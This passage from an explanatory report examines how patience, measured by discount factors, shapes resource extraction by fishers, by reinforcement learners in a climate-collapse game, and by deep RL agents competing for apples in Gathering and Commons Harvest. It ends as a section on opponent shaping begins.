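A two-week discount factor of 0.63, compounded over a year, would give next year's catch almost no weight. By comparison, the discount rates Joosten cites for Irish Sea fishers correspond to yearly factors of 0.71 to 0.80. The Zanzibar test probably reflects how badly people needed cash that fortnight as well as how much they cared about the distant future. It can still rank fishers by patience, but its discount factors can't be used directly in a model with yearly harvests.

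Javaid and colleagues measured extraction in two ways. The first was income per hour of fishing, which they calculated from what fishers told them about their income and working hours. They argue that this is a reasonable measure of extraction because differences in income come mostly from the power of the gear and how skillfully fishers use it.

The second measure came from a game that the researchers presented as a shared fishery. Groups of six fishers who knew each other played five rounds, and in each round every player privately chose how many tokens to take from a pool. Each token paid 1 unit to the player who took it, or 1/6 of a unit to each of the six players if it was left in the pool. The article's payoff formula includes no regrowth. In half of the groups, chosen at random, players had to wait 14 days for the money from tokens left in the pool.

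A player who cares only about their own earnings should take as many tokens as possible, whatever their discount factor. The delay makes leaving tokens even less attractive, especially to impatient players, so if patience affected behaviour, patient players should have taken less.

The table shows the estimates from the simplest models, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the article's standard errors. The patience column compares a discount factor of 1 with one of 0.

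| Measure of extraction | Effect of patience | Effect of present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Income per hour of fishing | +11% (−24 to +61) | −25% (−44 to 0) |
| Tokens per round, no delay | 0 (−21 to +21) | −8 (−33 to +18) |
| Tokens per round, 14-day delay | +24 (+2 to +45) | +4 (−16 to +23) |

In the groups with a delay, the average player took 75 tokens a round, and a fisher one standard deviation more patient than another took about 9 more. In the income data, present-biased fishers earned about a quarter less per hour, and the gap widened to 36% once Javaid and colleagues adjusted for age, education, boat type and similar factors.

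Javaid and colleagues regard the two results as consistent with each other, but present bias predicts income and not behaviour in the game, while the discount factor predicts behaviour in the game and not income. The effect of patience differs by about 24 tokens between the groups with and without a delay, but the standard error is about 15, so chance could explain the gap. The gap is clearer after the researchers add controls for present bias, attitude to risk and cellphones, at about 29 tokens with a standard error of 14. The data give good reason to doubt that patient fishers always take less, but only moderate support for the claim that they take more.

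Javaid and colleagues argue that their results differ from Fehr and Leibbrandt's because the earlier study concerned something close to private property, where a patient owner has a clear reason to conserve. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because Fehr and Leibbrandt describe the fishing grounds as open access. The two studies also measure extraction differently. Mesh size indicates how much harm a fisher does to young fish, while hourly income indicates how productively they fish. An impatient fisher with a cheap, fine net and a small catch would look destructive if judged by mesh size but restrained if judged by income.

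### How patience can increase extraction

Javaid and colleagues take their main explanation from the economist Y. H. Farzin, who described two opposing effects of patience. The conservation effect is that patient users have a reason to protect the stock, because they value future catches. But patient users are also more willing to give up consumption now to buy equipment that pays off later. Impatient users invest less in equipment and so extract less, which Farzin called the disinvestment effect.

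An invented example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that six fishers share a ground and that a more powerful net costs 100. From the next season on, each such net adds 30 a season to its owner's catch but takes 10 from the catch of every fisher, including the owner. A fisher who buys one therefore gains 20 a season, which is worth 20δ/(1 − δ) at the time of purchase, where δ is the discount factor. This comes to 180 when δ is 0.9, so the fisher buys the net, but only 80 when δ is 0.8, so the fisher does not. If all six are patient enough to buy, each gains 30 from their own net and loses 60 to the damage from all six, which leaves everyone 30 worse off every season.

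A sole owner of the ground, however patient, would never buy this net, because they would bear the whole loss of 60. Patience does harm here because each buyer pays the full price of the net but bears only a sixth of the damage. In Joosten's model, by contrast, the harmful gear costs no more than the harmless gear, and impatient users are the ones who choose it. Whether patience protects a stock can therefore depend on whether destructive gear requires a large payment up front.

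In *When Patience Leads to Destruction*, Javaid, Janssen and colleagues (2017) apply both effects to the choice of destructive fishing gear, using agent-based modelling, which simulates the decisions of many individuals. The Zanzibar survey gives some direct support for the investment effect. Among the 160 fishers who could reliably estimate what their gear had cost, the more patient had invested more. The support is incomplete because patience did not clearly predict income per hour. If patient fishers bought better gear and it greatly increased their catch, they should have earned more per hour.

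The investment effect also can't explain the result of the game, because players in those five rounds chose only how many tokens to take and had no gear to buy. Javaid and colleagues offer a second explanation based on cognitive ability, which they measured with a paid memory test. Fishers who did better on the test were more patient and also took more tokens. They may have been better at predicting that others would take a lot, and so saw little point in leaving tokens in the pool. Javaid and colleagues can't rule out that cognitive ability is the main cause of higher extraction and that patience merely accompanies it.

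The delay in the game gives firmer evidence of cause and effect than the patience scores, because the groups that had to wait were chosen at random. Javaid's doctoral thesis, *Temporal dilemma, time preferences and natural resource extraction*, compared groups with and without such a delay. When players could choose how to fish, more of those who had to wait for the benefits of conservation tried a destructive method at least once. When they could not choose the method, fishing effort did not differ between the two sets of groups. Delay alone can therefore push people towards destructive methods, even though in the same line of research more patient individuals did not extract less.

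### Poverty and the state of the stock

None of these researchers could assign patience to fishers at random, so other differences between patient and impatient fishers may explain the results. The most obvious is poverty, which UNU-WIDER notes is highly correlated with impatience in the Ghanaian research. A poor fisher may prefer money today because the household needs food, and may use a fine net because even small fish can be sold or eaten. Such a fisher would appear impatient and destructive even if they cared a great deal about future catches.

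Poverty could also explain the result of the Zanzibar survey, which used hourly income to measure extraction. Fishers who earn little have a greater need for money the same day, so low earnings could cause the choices that the test classifies as present bias. Javaid and colleagues consider this unlikely because most of their participants lived at subsistence level and had similar wealth. But hourly incomes in the sample ranged from 286 to 16,667 shillings, so participants may have differed greatly in how urgently they needed cash.

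The work itself may also shape patience. Javaid and colleagues mention that fishers who use traditional basket traps may become used to thinking further ahead, but they doubt that this matters much, since most of their participants had used several kinds of gear. Johnson and Saunders (2014), in *Time preferences and the management of coral reef fisheries*, tested 153 fishers and 197 scuba divers on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire, and found an average discount factor of 0.82 for the fishers and 0.91 for the divers. This difference may arise because people with different levels of patience choose different activities, or it may come from income or from the activities themselves.

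Even a reliable link between patience and individual catches would not show what happens to the stock, which also depends on how many people fish, how fast the fish breed, and how each fisher responds to the others. Comparing fishers within one group can also mislead. In the Levhari–Mirman fishery, each user's share of the stock is only about a sixth smaller in a pair of patient users than in a pair of impatient ones. But in the mixed pair, the impatient user takes about two and a half times as much as the patient one, so a researcher who saw only that pair might expect impatient users to cut their fishing by more than half if they all became patient.

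## Reinforcement learners facing the collapse of a shared environment

In a model, researchers can change an agent's discount factor and leave everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real fisher. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) did this in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* for reinforcement learners whose shared environment can collapse. In their model, which was motivated by climate change, each player decides every year whether to contribute to a public good, and each one who refuses makes a collapse more likely. Their published results come from groups with one shared discount factor. The results later in this section for a pair with different discount factors are a new calculation from the same equations.

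### The collapse game

The environment is either prosperous or degraded. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024), a set of lecture notes that reproduces the 2020 result, uses two players. In the prosperous state, a player who cooperates pays 5 into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.2 and the players split it equally, so a single contribution returns 3 to each player.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
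|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −2 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

On these payoffs alone the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the players' choices also affect the risk that the environment collapses. The probability of collapse that year is q if both players defect, q/2 if only one defects, and zero if both cooperate. In the year of a collapse and in every degraded year after it, each player receives m, which is usually negative, whatever either of them does. The environment recovers with probability p a year, and the players cannot speed this up.

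Barfuss chose values of q and p to resemble the climate. He set q at 0.02 because business as usual leaves about 50 years to avert a collapse, and p at 0.0001 because the Earth could stay locked in a bad state for millennia.

Players in this game are anonymous and respond to the state of the environment but not to what anyone did earlier. They therefore can't retaliate, build a reputation or make an agreement, so any reason to cooperate has to come from the environment.

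### What cooperation is worth

Suppose that both players stick to one choice in the prosperous state. Let π be a player's payoff there and κ the yearly chance of collapse, which is 0, q/2 or q. The values of the prosperous state, V, and the degraded state, W, are then

V = (1 − γ)[(1 − κ)π + κm] + γ[(1 − κ)V + κW]

W = (1 − γ)m + γ[pV + (1 − p)W].

Each line adds this year's payoff to the discounted value of wherever the environment is next year. The factor 1 − γ turns the total into a yearly average, so 1 unit every year is worth exactly 1 to a player with any discount factor. Solving the two equations gives

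V = Fπ + (1 − F)m, with F = (1 − κ)(1 − γ + γp)/(1 − γ + γp + γκ).

F is the share of the player's total weight that falls on years in which the environment stays prosperous. An impatient player has a high F even if it defects, because most of its weight falls on the years before the likely collapse. A patient player that defects has a much lower F.

The table applies this formula to the climate values with m = −6. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 in every row.

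| Discount factor | Effective horizon in years | Defect while the other cooperates | Cooperate while the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.49 | −2.67 | −1.74 |
| 0.98 | 50 | −0.01 | −3.34 | −3.02 |
| 0.995 | 200 | −2.98 | −4.66 | −4.80 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. At 0.98, a player does best by matching the other's choice. It earns 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and −0.01 by defecting against one, but it still does better by defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and the players have to coordinate on the better one. At 0.995, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. Barfuss calls the three cases tragedy, coordination and comedy.

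He calls the incentive to exploit a cooperator greed, and the incentive to defect against a defector fear. With these payoffs, greed disappears once patience is high enough to bring F for a lone defector down to (1 − m)/(3 − m). For m = −6, greed disappears at a discount factor of about 0.965 and fear at about 0.990.

| Payoff m in a degraded year | Greed disappears above | Fear disappears above |
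|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.985 (66 years) | never |
| −6 | 0.965 (28 years) | 0.990 (96 years) |
| −10 | 0.945 (18 years) | 0.969 (32 years) |

A more severe collapse can therefore make up for less patience, but unless m is below about −4, no discount factor makes cooperation the best response to a defector, because the player would be giving up 2 a year to postpone an outcome only slightly worse. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) describes caring for the future as essential for collaboration. The middle column supports that for these values, though caring for the future is not sufficient for a comedy.

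How long the damage lasts also matters. *Ecological Public Good*, from the documentation of the pyCRLD software library, works through a case of the same game with m = −4, q = 0.2, a recovery chance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and finds coordination. The formula above implies that even perfectly patient players would still fear a defector here, because a collapse lasts only ten rounds on average. If recovery took 10,000 rounds instead, that fear would disappear above a discount factor of about 0.97.

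In the four-player stock at the start of this report, even fully patient users were tempted to overfish, because an over-user bore only a quarter of a temporary loss. In the collapse game, a defector suffers the whole of m for a very long time, as does everyone else. This makes the game a favourable test for patience. It models a threat such as the loss of a stable climate better than it models a fishery in which users divide a smaller catch.

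### How the players learn

The players in the 2020 model do not solve these equations. They learn by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the learner (the critic) estimates how good each state is and another (the actor) adjusts how often the learner takes each action. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), give a learning equation of the same general form:

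new probability of an action = old probability × exp(αδ)/Z.

Here α is the learning rate, and δ measures how much better the action turns out than the player expected, counting the reward and the discounted value of the next state. Z rescales the results so that the probabilities add to 1. If a player cooperates half the time, α is 0.1, and δ is 1 for cooperation and −1 for defection, the probability of cooperating rises to 55%.

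With small steps, this behaves much like the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types that do better than average spread through a population. Here the equation describes one learner's mix of actions instead of a population's mix of types. It averages out luck, so each player adjusts as if it knew exactly what each action would bring on average, given the other player's current behaviour. The players can be very patient, but they are naive learners.

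The learning equation matters most in the coordination range, where the payoffs alone do not determine the outcome. Barfuss and Flack's team studied two players with m = −5, a collapse chance of 0.2 under mutual defection and a recovery chance of 0.01. They started the learners from 250 random pairs of strategies at each discount factor. Every pair ended in full defection at discount factors below 0.7 and in full cooperation above 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on the starting pair, and the share of pairs that led to cooperation grew with the discount factor.

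Pairs near the dividing line can appear to have settled when they haven't. Two pairs with almost identical starting strategies seemed to settle after about 180 steps, stayed there for more than 200 more, and then moved to opposite outcomes. Learning took about ten times as long at discount factors around 0.75 as at high ones. An experimenter who stopped early could record a stable compromise that doesn't exist.

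Whether the players cooperate also depends on how patient they were before. When the researchers slowly raised the discount factor while the players kept learning, the pair defected until about 0.83 and then switched to cooperation. When the researchers lowered it again, cooperation lasted until 0.7. At 0.75, then, a pair may be cooperating if its members used to be more patient, or defecting if they used to be less patient. A temporary rise in patience could therefore have lasting benefits, although this result comes from a smooth equation with two players, not from noisy learners in a large group. Noise may help, since the same article cites a comparison of the averaged equations with random simulations in which the randomness of learning made cooperation more likely.

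*Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems*, an older study, simulates users of a renewable resource. When they gave no weight to future returns, they stopped cooperating early and exhausted the resource. Giving the future more weight prolonged cooperation and in some runs reversed the overuse. But the simulated users knew that the experiment would end, and their discount factor fell as the remaining time shrank. Cooperation then eroded and the resource collapsed.

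### Why the return on contributions stops mattering in large groups

In a pair, each player gets back half of what its own contribution produces, so the return on contributions strongly affects the incentive to defect. At a discount factor of 0.99, if the fund grows by a factor of 1.2, greed disappears when m falls to about −1. If the fund grows by a factor of 1.4, greed has already disappeared at m = 0.5, where a degraded year still yields something.

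With N players, a contributor gets back only 1/N of what the contribution produces. A single defector also adds only q/N to the chance of collapse. As N grows, the player's own share of the return shrinks towards nothing, and the decision comes down to saving the contribution, c, or slightly reducing the chance of losing m. Working this out from the value equations for a group in which everyone else cooperates, greed disappears when

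−m/N ≥ c(1 − γ + γp)/[q(1 + γp)].

The fund's growth factor does not appear. This matches the result that Barfuss and colleagues report for large groups, where the critical collapse impact per player settles at a fixed value that does not depend on the return to contributions. Researchers usually treat that return as the main driver of a public goods dilemma, so the result changes where they should look for a remedy. For example, making climate protection more productive would do little to strengthen any one contributor's incentive to contribute.

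For players to cooperate, the loss each one suffers in a degraded year, divided by the number of players, must reach a fixed value. For the climate values, a contribution of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, that value is about 2.5. In a group of 1,000, each member must therefore stand to lose about 2,500 a year, which is 500 times the contribution. If everyone else is defecting, the required loss rises to about 7,300. More patient players need a smaller loss, but the result suggests that patience alone is unlikely to make large anonymous groups cooperate. A world of a few negotiating blocs would be much closer to the favourable two-player case than a world of billions of individuals.

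### One patient player and one impatient player

Barfuss's notation gives each player its own discount factor, but he solves the equations with a single shared one, though the equations allow different ones. Each player's best choice depends on its own row in the first table of values, so the results for two players with different discount factors follow directly.

With the climate values and m = −6 again, suppose an impatient player with a discount factor of 0.95 is paired with a more patient one. The impatient player defects whatever its partner does. A partner with a discount factor of 0.98 would cooperate with an equally patient player, but it defects against the impatient one. A partner with a discount factor of 0.995 cooperates even though the impatient player defects.

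| Patient player's discount factor | Its choice | Its value | Impatient player's value | Average years until collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Defects | −3.02 | −1.74 | 50 |
| 0.995 | Cooperates | −4.66 | 1.49 | 100 |

(The two values in the third column belong to players who weigh the future differently, so they do not show that the second player is worse off than the first.)

While the environment stays prosperous, the patient player, cooperating alone, loses 2 a year and the impatient player gains 3. The patient player's restraint doubles the expected time until the collapse. This raises its own value by only 0.14, from −4.80 to −4.66, and the impatient player's by 3.23, from −1.74 to 1.49. The patient player benefits from cooperating but gives nearly all of the benefit to the other, as the patient user of harmless gear did in Joosten's fishery.

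One impatient player also exposes the group to collapse. Two players with a discount factor of 0.995 would cooperate, and their environment would never collapse. In the unequal pair, the environment eventually collapses, with a 63% chance of this happening within a century, even though the patient player does everything it can to prevent it.

If the impatient player also cooperated, its value would fall by about 0.5, while the patient player's would rise by 5.66. Both would be better off if the patient player paid the other a little more than 0.5 in each year the other cooperated, but the game does not allow such payments. Without them, learning should not change the outcome shown in the table, because with these discount factors the patient player does better by cooperating, and the impatient one by defecting, against any fixed mix of the other's actions.

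One player can exploit the other even when both are equally patient. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) remove the public good in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, so players affect each other only through the environment. An exercise in Barfuss's lecture notes, *Ex*, sets out the model. Each player can conserve or intensify its use of the environment. Suppose conserving gives half the reward of intensifying, and a degraded environment gives no reward and has a 0.1 chance of recovering each round.

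If there is a 0.2 probability of collapse when both players intensify their use, a player needs a discount factor of about 0.98 to conserve when the other player does. If that probability is 0.8, much less patience is enough, and two players with discount factors of 0.2 are in a game of chicken, like Joosten's moderately patient fishers. The player who conserves gets 0.27 and the other gets 0.55. These figures come from applying the same value equations to the exercise. Where a single careless user can easily cause a collapse, whoever commits to carelessness first can force an equally impatient neighbour to hold back.

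### When players disagree about the danger

Barfuss and colleagues say that their results help explain why polarised beliefs about human-caused climate change can threaten global cooperation agreements. The equations show one way this could happen. If two players share a discount factor of 0.98 and both believe that m, the payoff in a degraded year, is −6, they are in the coordination range and cooperation can last. If one of them comes to believe that m is only −1, greed disappears for that player only at a discount factor of about 0.99, so it defects. The other player still believes in the full danger, but at 0.98 it does best to defect against a defector. One player's doubt is therefore enough to end cooperation even when both are equally patient, and the other player's defection does not show that it doubts the danger too.

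A player who expects others to be sceptics would do the same, even if it is wrong about them. Greater patience would remove the problem in this example. At a discount factor of 0.995, the convinced player cooperates whatever the other does. The sceptic then does best to cooperate too, because even a loss of 1 in every degraded year outweighs the gain from exploiting its partner. A sceptic who thought a degraded year brought no loss would still defect, but would expect to gain only slightly by it.

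The collapse game also assumes that danger does not affect players' patience. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the risk of human extinction makes people less patient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may never arrive. A greater danger then weakens the incentive to prevent it. This effect can be large in the collapse game. A 1% annual background risk of extinction, which neither player can influence, would lower a discount factor of 0.995 to about 0.985. With m = −6, a player who would otherwise cooperate whatever the other did would then cooperate only if the other did. The two findings are compatible, because a collapse that players expect to survive gives them a reason to act, while a risk of extinction makes them give less weight to the future.

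### Q-learners in repeated games

Most work on discount factors and simple learners uses games with no shared environment that can collapse. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. The players are usually Q-learners that occasionally choose a random action, and they repeat a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game whose payoffs never change.

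In one study, two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. They pick a random action 1% of the time. Cooperation is high when the players give future rewards a lot of weight (a high discount factor) and retain past experience (a low learning rate). Short-sighted players who retain past experience still cooperate at a moderate level. Players mostly defect when new outcomes quickly overwrite old ones.

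Patience therefore supports cooperation only if the learners have memory. The players reach cooperation through a pattern called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly. Each must see the other behave predictably for long enough to learn that the pattern leads to good payoffs. By the formula for permanent retaliation, a discount factor of only 0.17 could support cooperation in this game if both players adopted that strategy. But learners first have to find a strategy that sustains cooperation, and a high discount factor does not guarantee that they will.

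The same study gave both players the same learning rate and discount factor, yet found large differences in their payoffs near the boundaries of the high-cooperation region and almost none elsewhere. One learner can therefore do much better than another that is equally patient, so a researcher who sees exploitation cannot infer from it that the players have different planning horizons.

Studies of larger populations also mostly find more cooperation among learners who give more weight to the future. In one study, players on a grid interacted with their neighbours and learned with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Clusters of cooperators grew as the discount factor rose, until everyone cooperated, and the size of the temptation to defect made little difference. In public goods games on a grid, Q-learners who could observe whether cooperators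 or defectors were more common around them began to cooperate at a lower return on contributions than players who copied successful neighbours. Cooperation was strongest among players who kept their past experience and weighted the future heavily. In groups that overlap in more complicated ways, Zheng and colleagues report two abrupt jumps in cooperation as the return rises. An analysis of the first jump suggests that farsighted players who rarely experiment are more likely to reciprocate cooperation.

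These players have no stock to protect, so they value the future because of how other players will act, whereas players in the collapse game value it because of what will happen to the environment. A learner on a real commons has both reasons, and it would also have to discover through its own harvests that the resource can run out.

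## Deep reinforcement learners competing for apples

Learners in the collapse game chose between two actions and could not act on each other directly. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two experiments in which agents moved around a small grid, saw only part of it, and learned by trial and error how to collect apples and deal with rivals. In both experiments the agents learned to attack each other, and in the first, the more patient agents attacked more often.

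### Gathering

Two agents play Gathering, a game built by Leibo and colleagues. Each apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. A hit doesn't change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

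Harvesting can't ruin this resource because every apple comes back on schedule, however quickly the agents pick. The agents compete only over who gets each apple. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat firing a beam at the other agent, rather than eating apples, as defection. They measure aggression by how often agents fire the beam, relative to the time both agents are in play.

Each agent has its own deep Q-network, sees the squares around it, and chooses among eight actions: four moves, two turns, firing and standing still. The share of its actions that are random falls from 100% to about 10% over training. At the default discount factor of 0.99, an agent's effective horizon is 100 steps, a tenth of an episode.

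After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more in games where apples returned slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful and removals short, with aggressive ones trained under the opposite conditions. Most of the social dilemmas they found this way were prisoner's dilemmas. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one collects more than either of two peaceful agents would, because it often has the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

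### Why patient agents fired more

When Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily, except where apples were very abundant. They suggest this is probably because attacking a rival brings only a delayed reward, since the attacker has to spend time chasing and aiming before it can collect apples undisturbed.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each agent collects one apple per step while both are in play. An attacker collects nothing during the ten steps an attack takes, then collects one extra apple per step for 25 steps. The table shows the attacker's discounted losses and gains.

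| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Apples lost during the attack | Extra apples afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.6 | 20.1 |

The attack is worthwhile if the discount factor is above about 0.945, an effective horizon of 18 steps. If apples regrow faster than a lone agent can collect them, the last column is zero at any discount factor. Leibo and colleagues give this explanation for the peaceful behavior they found in very abundant environments.

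Patience has the same effect here as it did for the fishers who could buy a more powerful net, except that Gathering has no stock for a patient agent to protect. The result shows that foresight can make agents more aggressive, but not whether that effect would outweigh the incentive to conserve if overharvesting also did lasting harm.

An agent's ability affects how much it cooperates, as does its patience. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, reports that agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, a second game in which two agents hunt prey, hunting together is the harder skill, and larger networks led to more cooperation. A higher discount factor, meaning more patience, led to more defection in both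 games, so its effect was not simply that of greater ability.

Leibo and colleagues describe no game between a patient agent and an impatient one. Their matches between aggressive and peaceful agents suggest that a patient agent would collect more apples than an impatient one if it alone learned to fire. That would reverse the outcome of the fishery models, where the impatient user took the larger catch. But the agents in Leibo's matches differed in their training conditions, not in their discount factors, so this is a guess.

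### Apples that can run out

In the second experiment, unlike in Gathering, agents could permanently exhaust the apples. It used Commons Harvest, a game Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples in this game regrow only near other apples, and the chance that an empty site regrows its apple depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it.

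| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No regrowth until the next episode |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the apples reset. The agents again learn with deep Q-networks and a default discount factor of 0.99. A single hit with the beam removes a rival for 25 steps, and neither agent directly gains or loses points from the hit.

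An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Groups have a harder problem, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent stands beside the last apple in a patch, with four empty sites around it. If it leaves the apple, the four sites produce a new one about every 25 steps, and the agent can eat each as it appears. With a discount factor of 0.99, that supply is worth about 4 apples, so the agent should leave the last one. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth only 0.36, so the agent should eat the last apple.

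Competition can make a patient agent harvest like an impatient one. If rivals have a 10% chance per step of taking the last apple, the future supply is worth only about 0.33 apples, even with a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent should eat the apple at once. The same is true whenever the chance is above about 3% per step.

### Depletion and recovery

Since one agent's score reveals little about the state of the group, Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

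- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 when every agent collects the same amount.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and an early rush gives much less.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are in play and not waiting out a removal.

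For about the first 900 episodes, agents moved largely at random and ate whatever apples they came across. The stock stayed healthy, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it.

By then each agent had become so good at picking apples that, between roughly episodes 900 and 1,500, the group stripped the map too quickly for it to recover. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when acting at random.

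Efficiency and sustainability then recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels, while peace declined. Agents had learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they kept using the beam even when apples were more plentiful.

### Preservation without restraint

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents being in play. Each hit takes one harvester off the map for 25 steps, which gives the apples time to regrow. For example, if each of twelve agents spends 50 steps in play between removals, an average of eight are harvesting at a time. The stock may then last even if those eight eat as fast as they can.

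A map full of apples at the end of an episode is therefore poor evidence that agents are holding back. The sustainability measure records only when agents eat, so it rises whether they leave apples alone or spend time off the map. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, final sustainability was much lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. If voluntary restraint had produced the recovery, the recovery should have appeared without the beam too.

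However, excluding others can lead an agent to harvest with restraint. In another test, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to drive the others out of part of the map, where it kept a healthy stock and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven mostly depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent had turned part of the commons into something close to private property, so it was likely to collect the apples it left to grow.

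Walls made exclusion easier even when every agent had a beam. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer. The first learner had no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls.

After 3,000 episodes, agents that used the beam collected more on average than agents that did not, regardless of how many of each were in the game. The only equilibrium between these two strategies was for every agent to fire, although the group did best with seven agents that never fired. Individual and group interests conflicted in the same way in Gathering.

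In an appendix, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents with different planning horizons in one game. They combined agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 in varying numbers and plotted the average return of each type. They do not discuss the result, and their account of depletion and recovery does not depend on it. They clearly explain how a group can preserve apples, but do not state whether patient agents exploit impatient ones.

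### What sustains the apples in newer experiments

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes its last stage as agents adopting more sustainable harvesting. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attributes it to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. The test without a beam favours Wu's reading of the 2017 result. In newer versions of the game, though, agents have sustained the supply of apples while removing fewer competitors, or none.

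Being able to exclude others does not always lead selfish learners to preserve the apples either. Wu trained ten agents with deep Q-networks in a new version of Harvest that kept the removal beam. Agents rewarded only for apples peaked at about 67 each per episode, then fell to about 50 as they learned to exhaust the patches. Training continued for more than 5,000 episodes, far beyond the point at which the 2017 agents began to recover. The two experiments differ in map and number of agents, so neither result refutes the other.

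Wu then gave the agents reputations. An agent lost standing when others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, and gained standing when it was next to such an apple and left it. It also lost standing for firing at an agent in good standing, but not for firing at one in bad standing. In some groups, agents shared their opinions with neighbours or with everyone.

With reputations, agents collected more than 110 apples each and ate them later in the episode. Fewer agents were off the map at any time, so the improvement can't have come from having fewer active harvesters. The agents must have been harvesting differently, though some may still have been singled out for exclusion. When everyone shared opinions, the apples lasted longest but equality fell, possibly because agents with bad reputations were hit repeatedly.

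Wu added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step, so a perfect reputation gave as much reward as eating an apple every step. Leaving the last apple then benefited the agent almost immediately, so the improvement did not require longer planning horizons. An agent that looks farsighted under this scheme may mainly be protecting its current reputation.

Other versions change what the beam does. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit moves the target to a random starting point, so the number of harvesters stays the same. The number of apples fell at first as agents learned to harvest efficiently, then rose and stayed stable to the end of each episode. Agents might still use such a beam to clear others from a patch, but they could not reduce harvesting pressure across the whole map by removing agents.

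In a third version, the shooter loses 1 point for a hit, the target loses 50, and nobody leaves the map. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) used these penalties in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, with agents that valued both other agents' future rewards and an equal division of those rewards. In Harvest and a river-cleaning game, these agents collected more in total and shared it more equally than standard learners.

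Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used the same fines with seven agents but did not let them see each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then applied that prediction to what the others saw and did to estimate how well they were doing. In the most successful version without access to others' rewards, the learning rule gave more credit to actions after which the others' prospects improved. An agent that stripped a patch lowered the others' prospects, so it became less likely to do so again. These groups collected twice as many points as groups of purely selfish learners, and on average ate their apples four times as late.

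Mohamed and colleagues call this restraint. Their beam doesn't remove agents, so removal can't explain it. Fear of a 50-point fine could still keep agents away from a patch, which would be exclusion in a broader sense.

Concern for others did not always help. Agents that could see each other's true rewards and disliked inequality either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their groups averaged a total of −1,935 points. Groups of agents that valued others' true rewards without comparing them to their own did much better, producing more than groups without access to those rewards, but one agent received nearly all the extra apples. These groups scored below purely selfish learners on a welfare measure that falls sharply when anyone is left with little.

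## Agents that plan for how others will learn

The patient agents in Gathering and Commons Harvest looked about a hundred steps ahead but treated their rivals as a fixed part of the environment, even though every beam hit and every stripped patch changed what those rivals learned. An agent that takes this into account needs a horizon that extends beyond the current episode, because the others may not update their policies until the episode ends. Researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for attempts to steer another agent's learning. Most of the experiments below put learning-aware agents and naive learners in the same group, so they provide evidence about mixed horizons. In most of them, however, the agents repeat a game with fixed payoffs and no stock that can run out.

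### What each kind of learner sees

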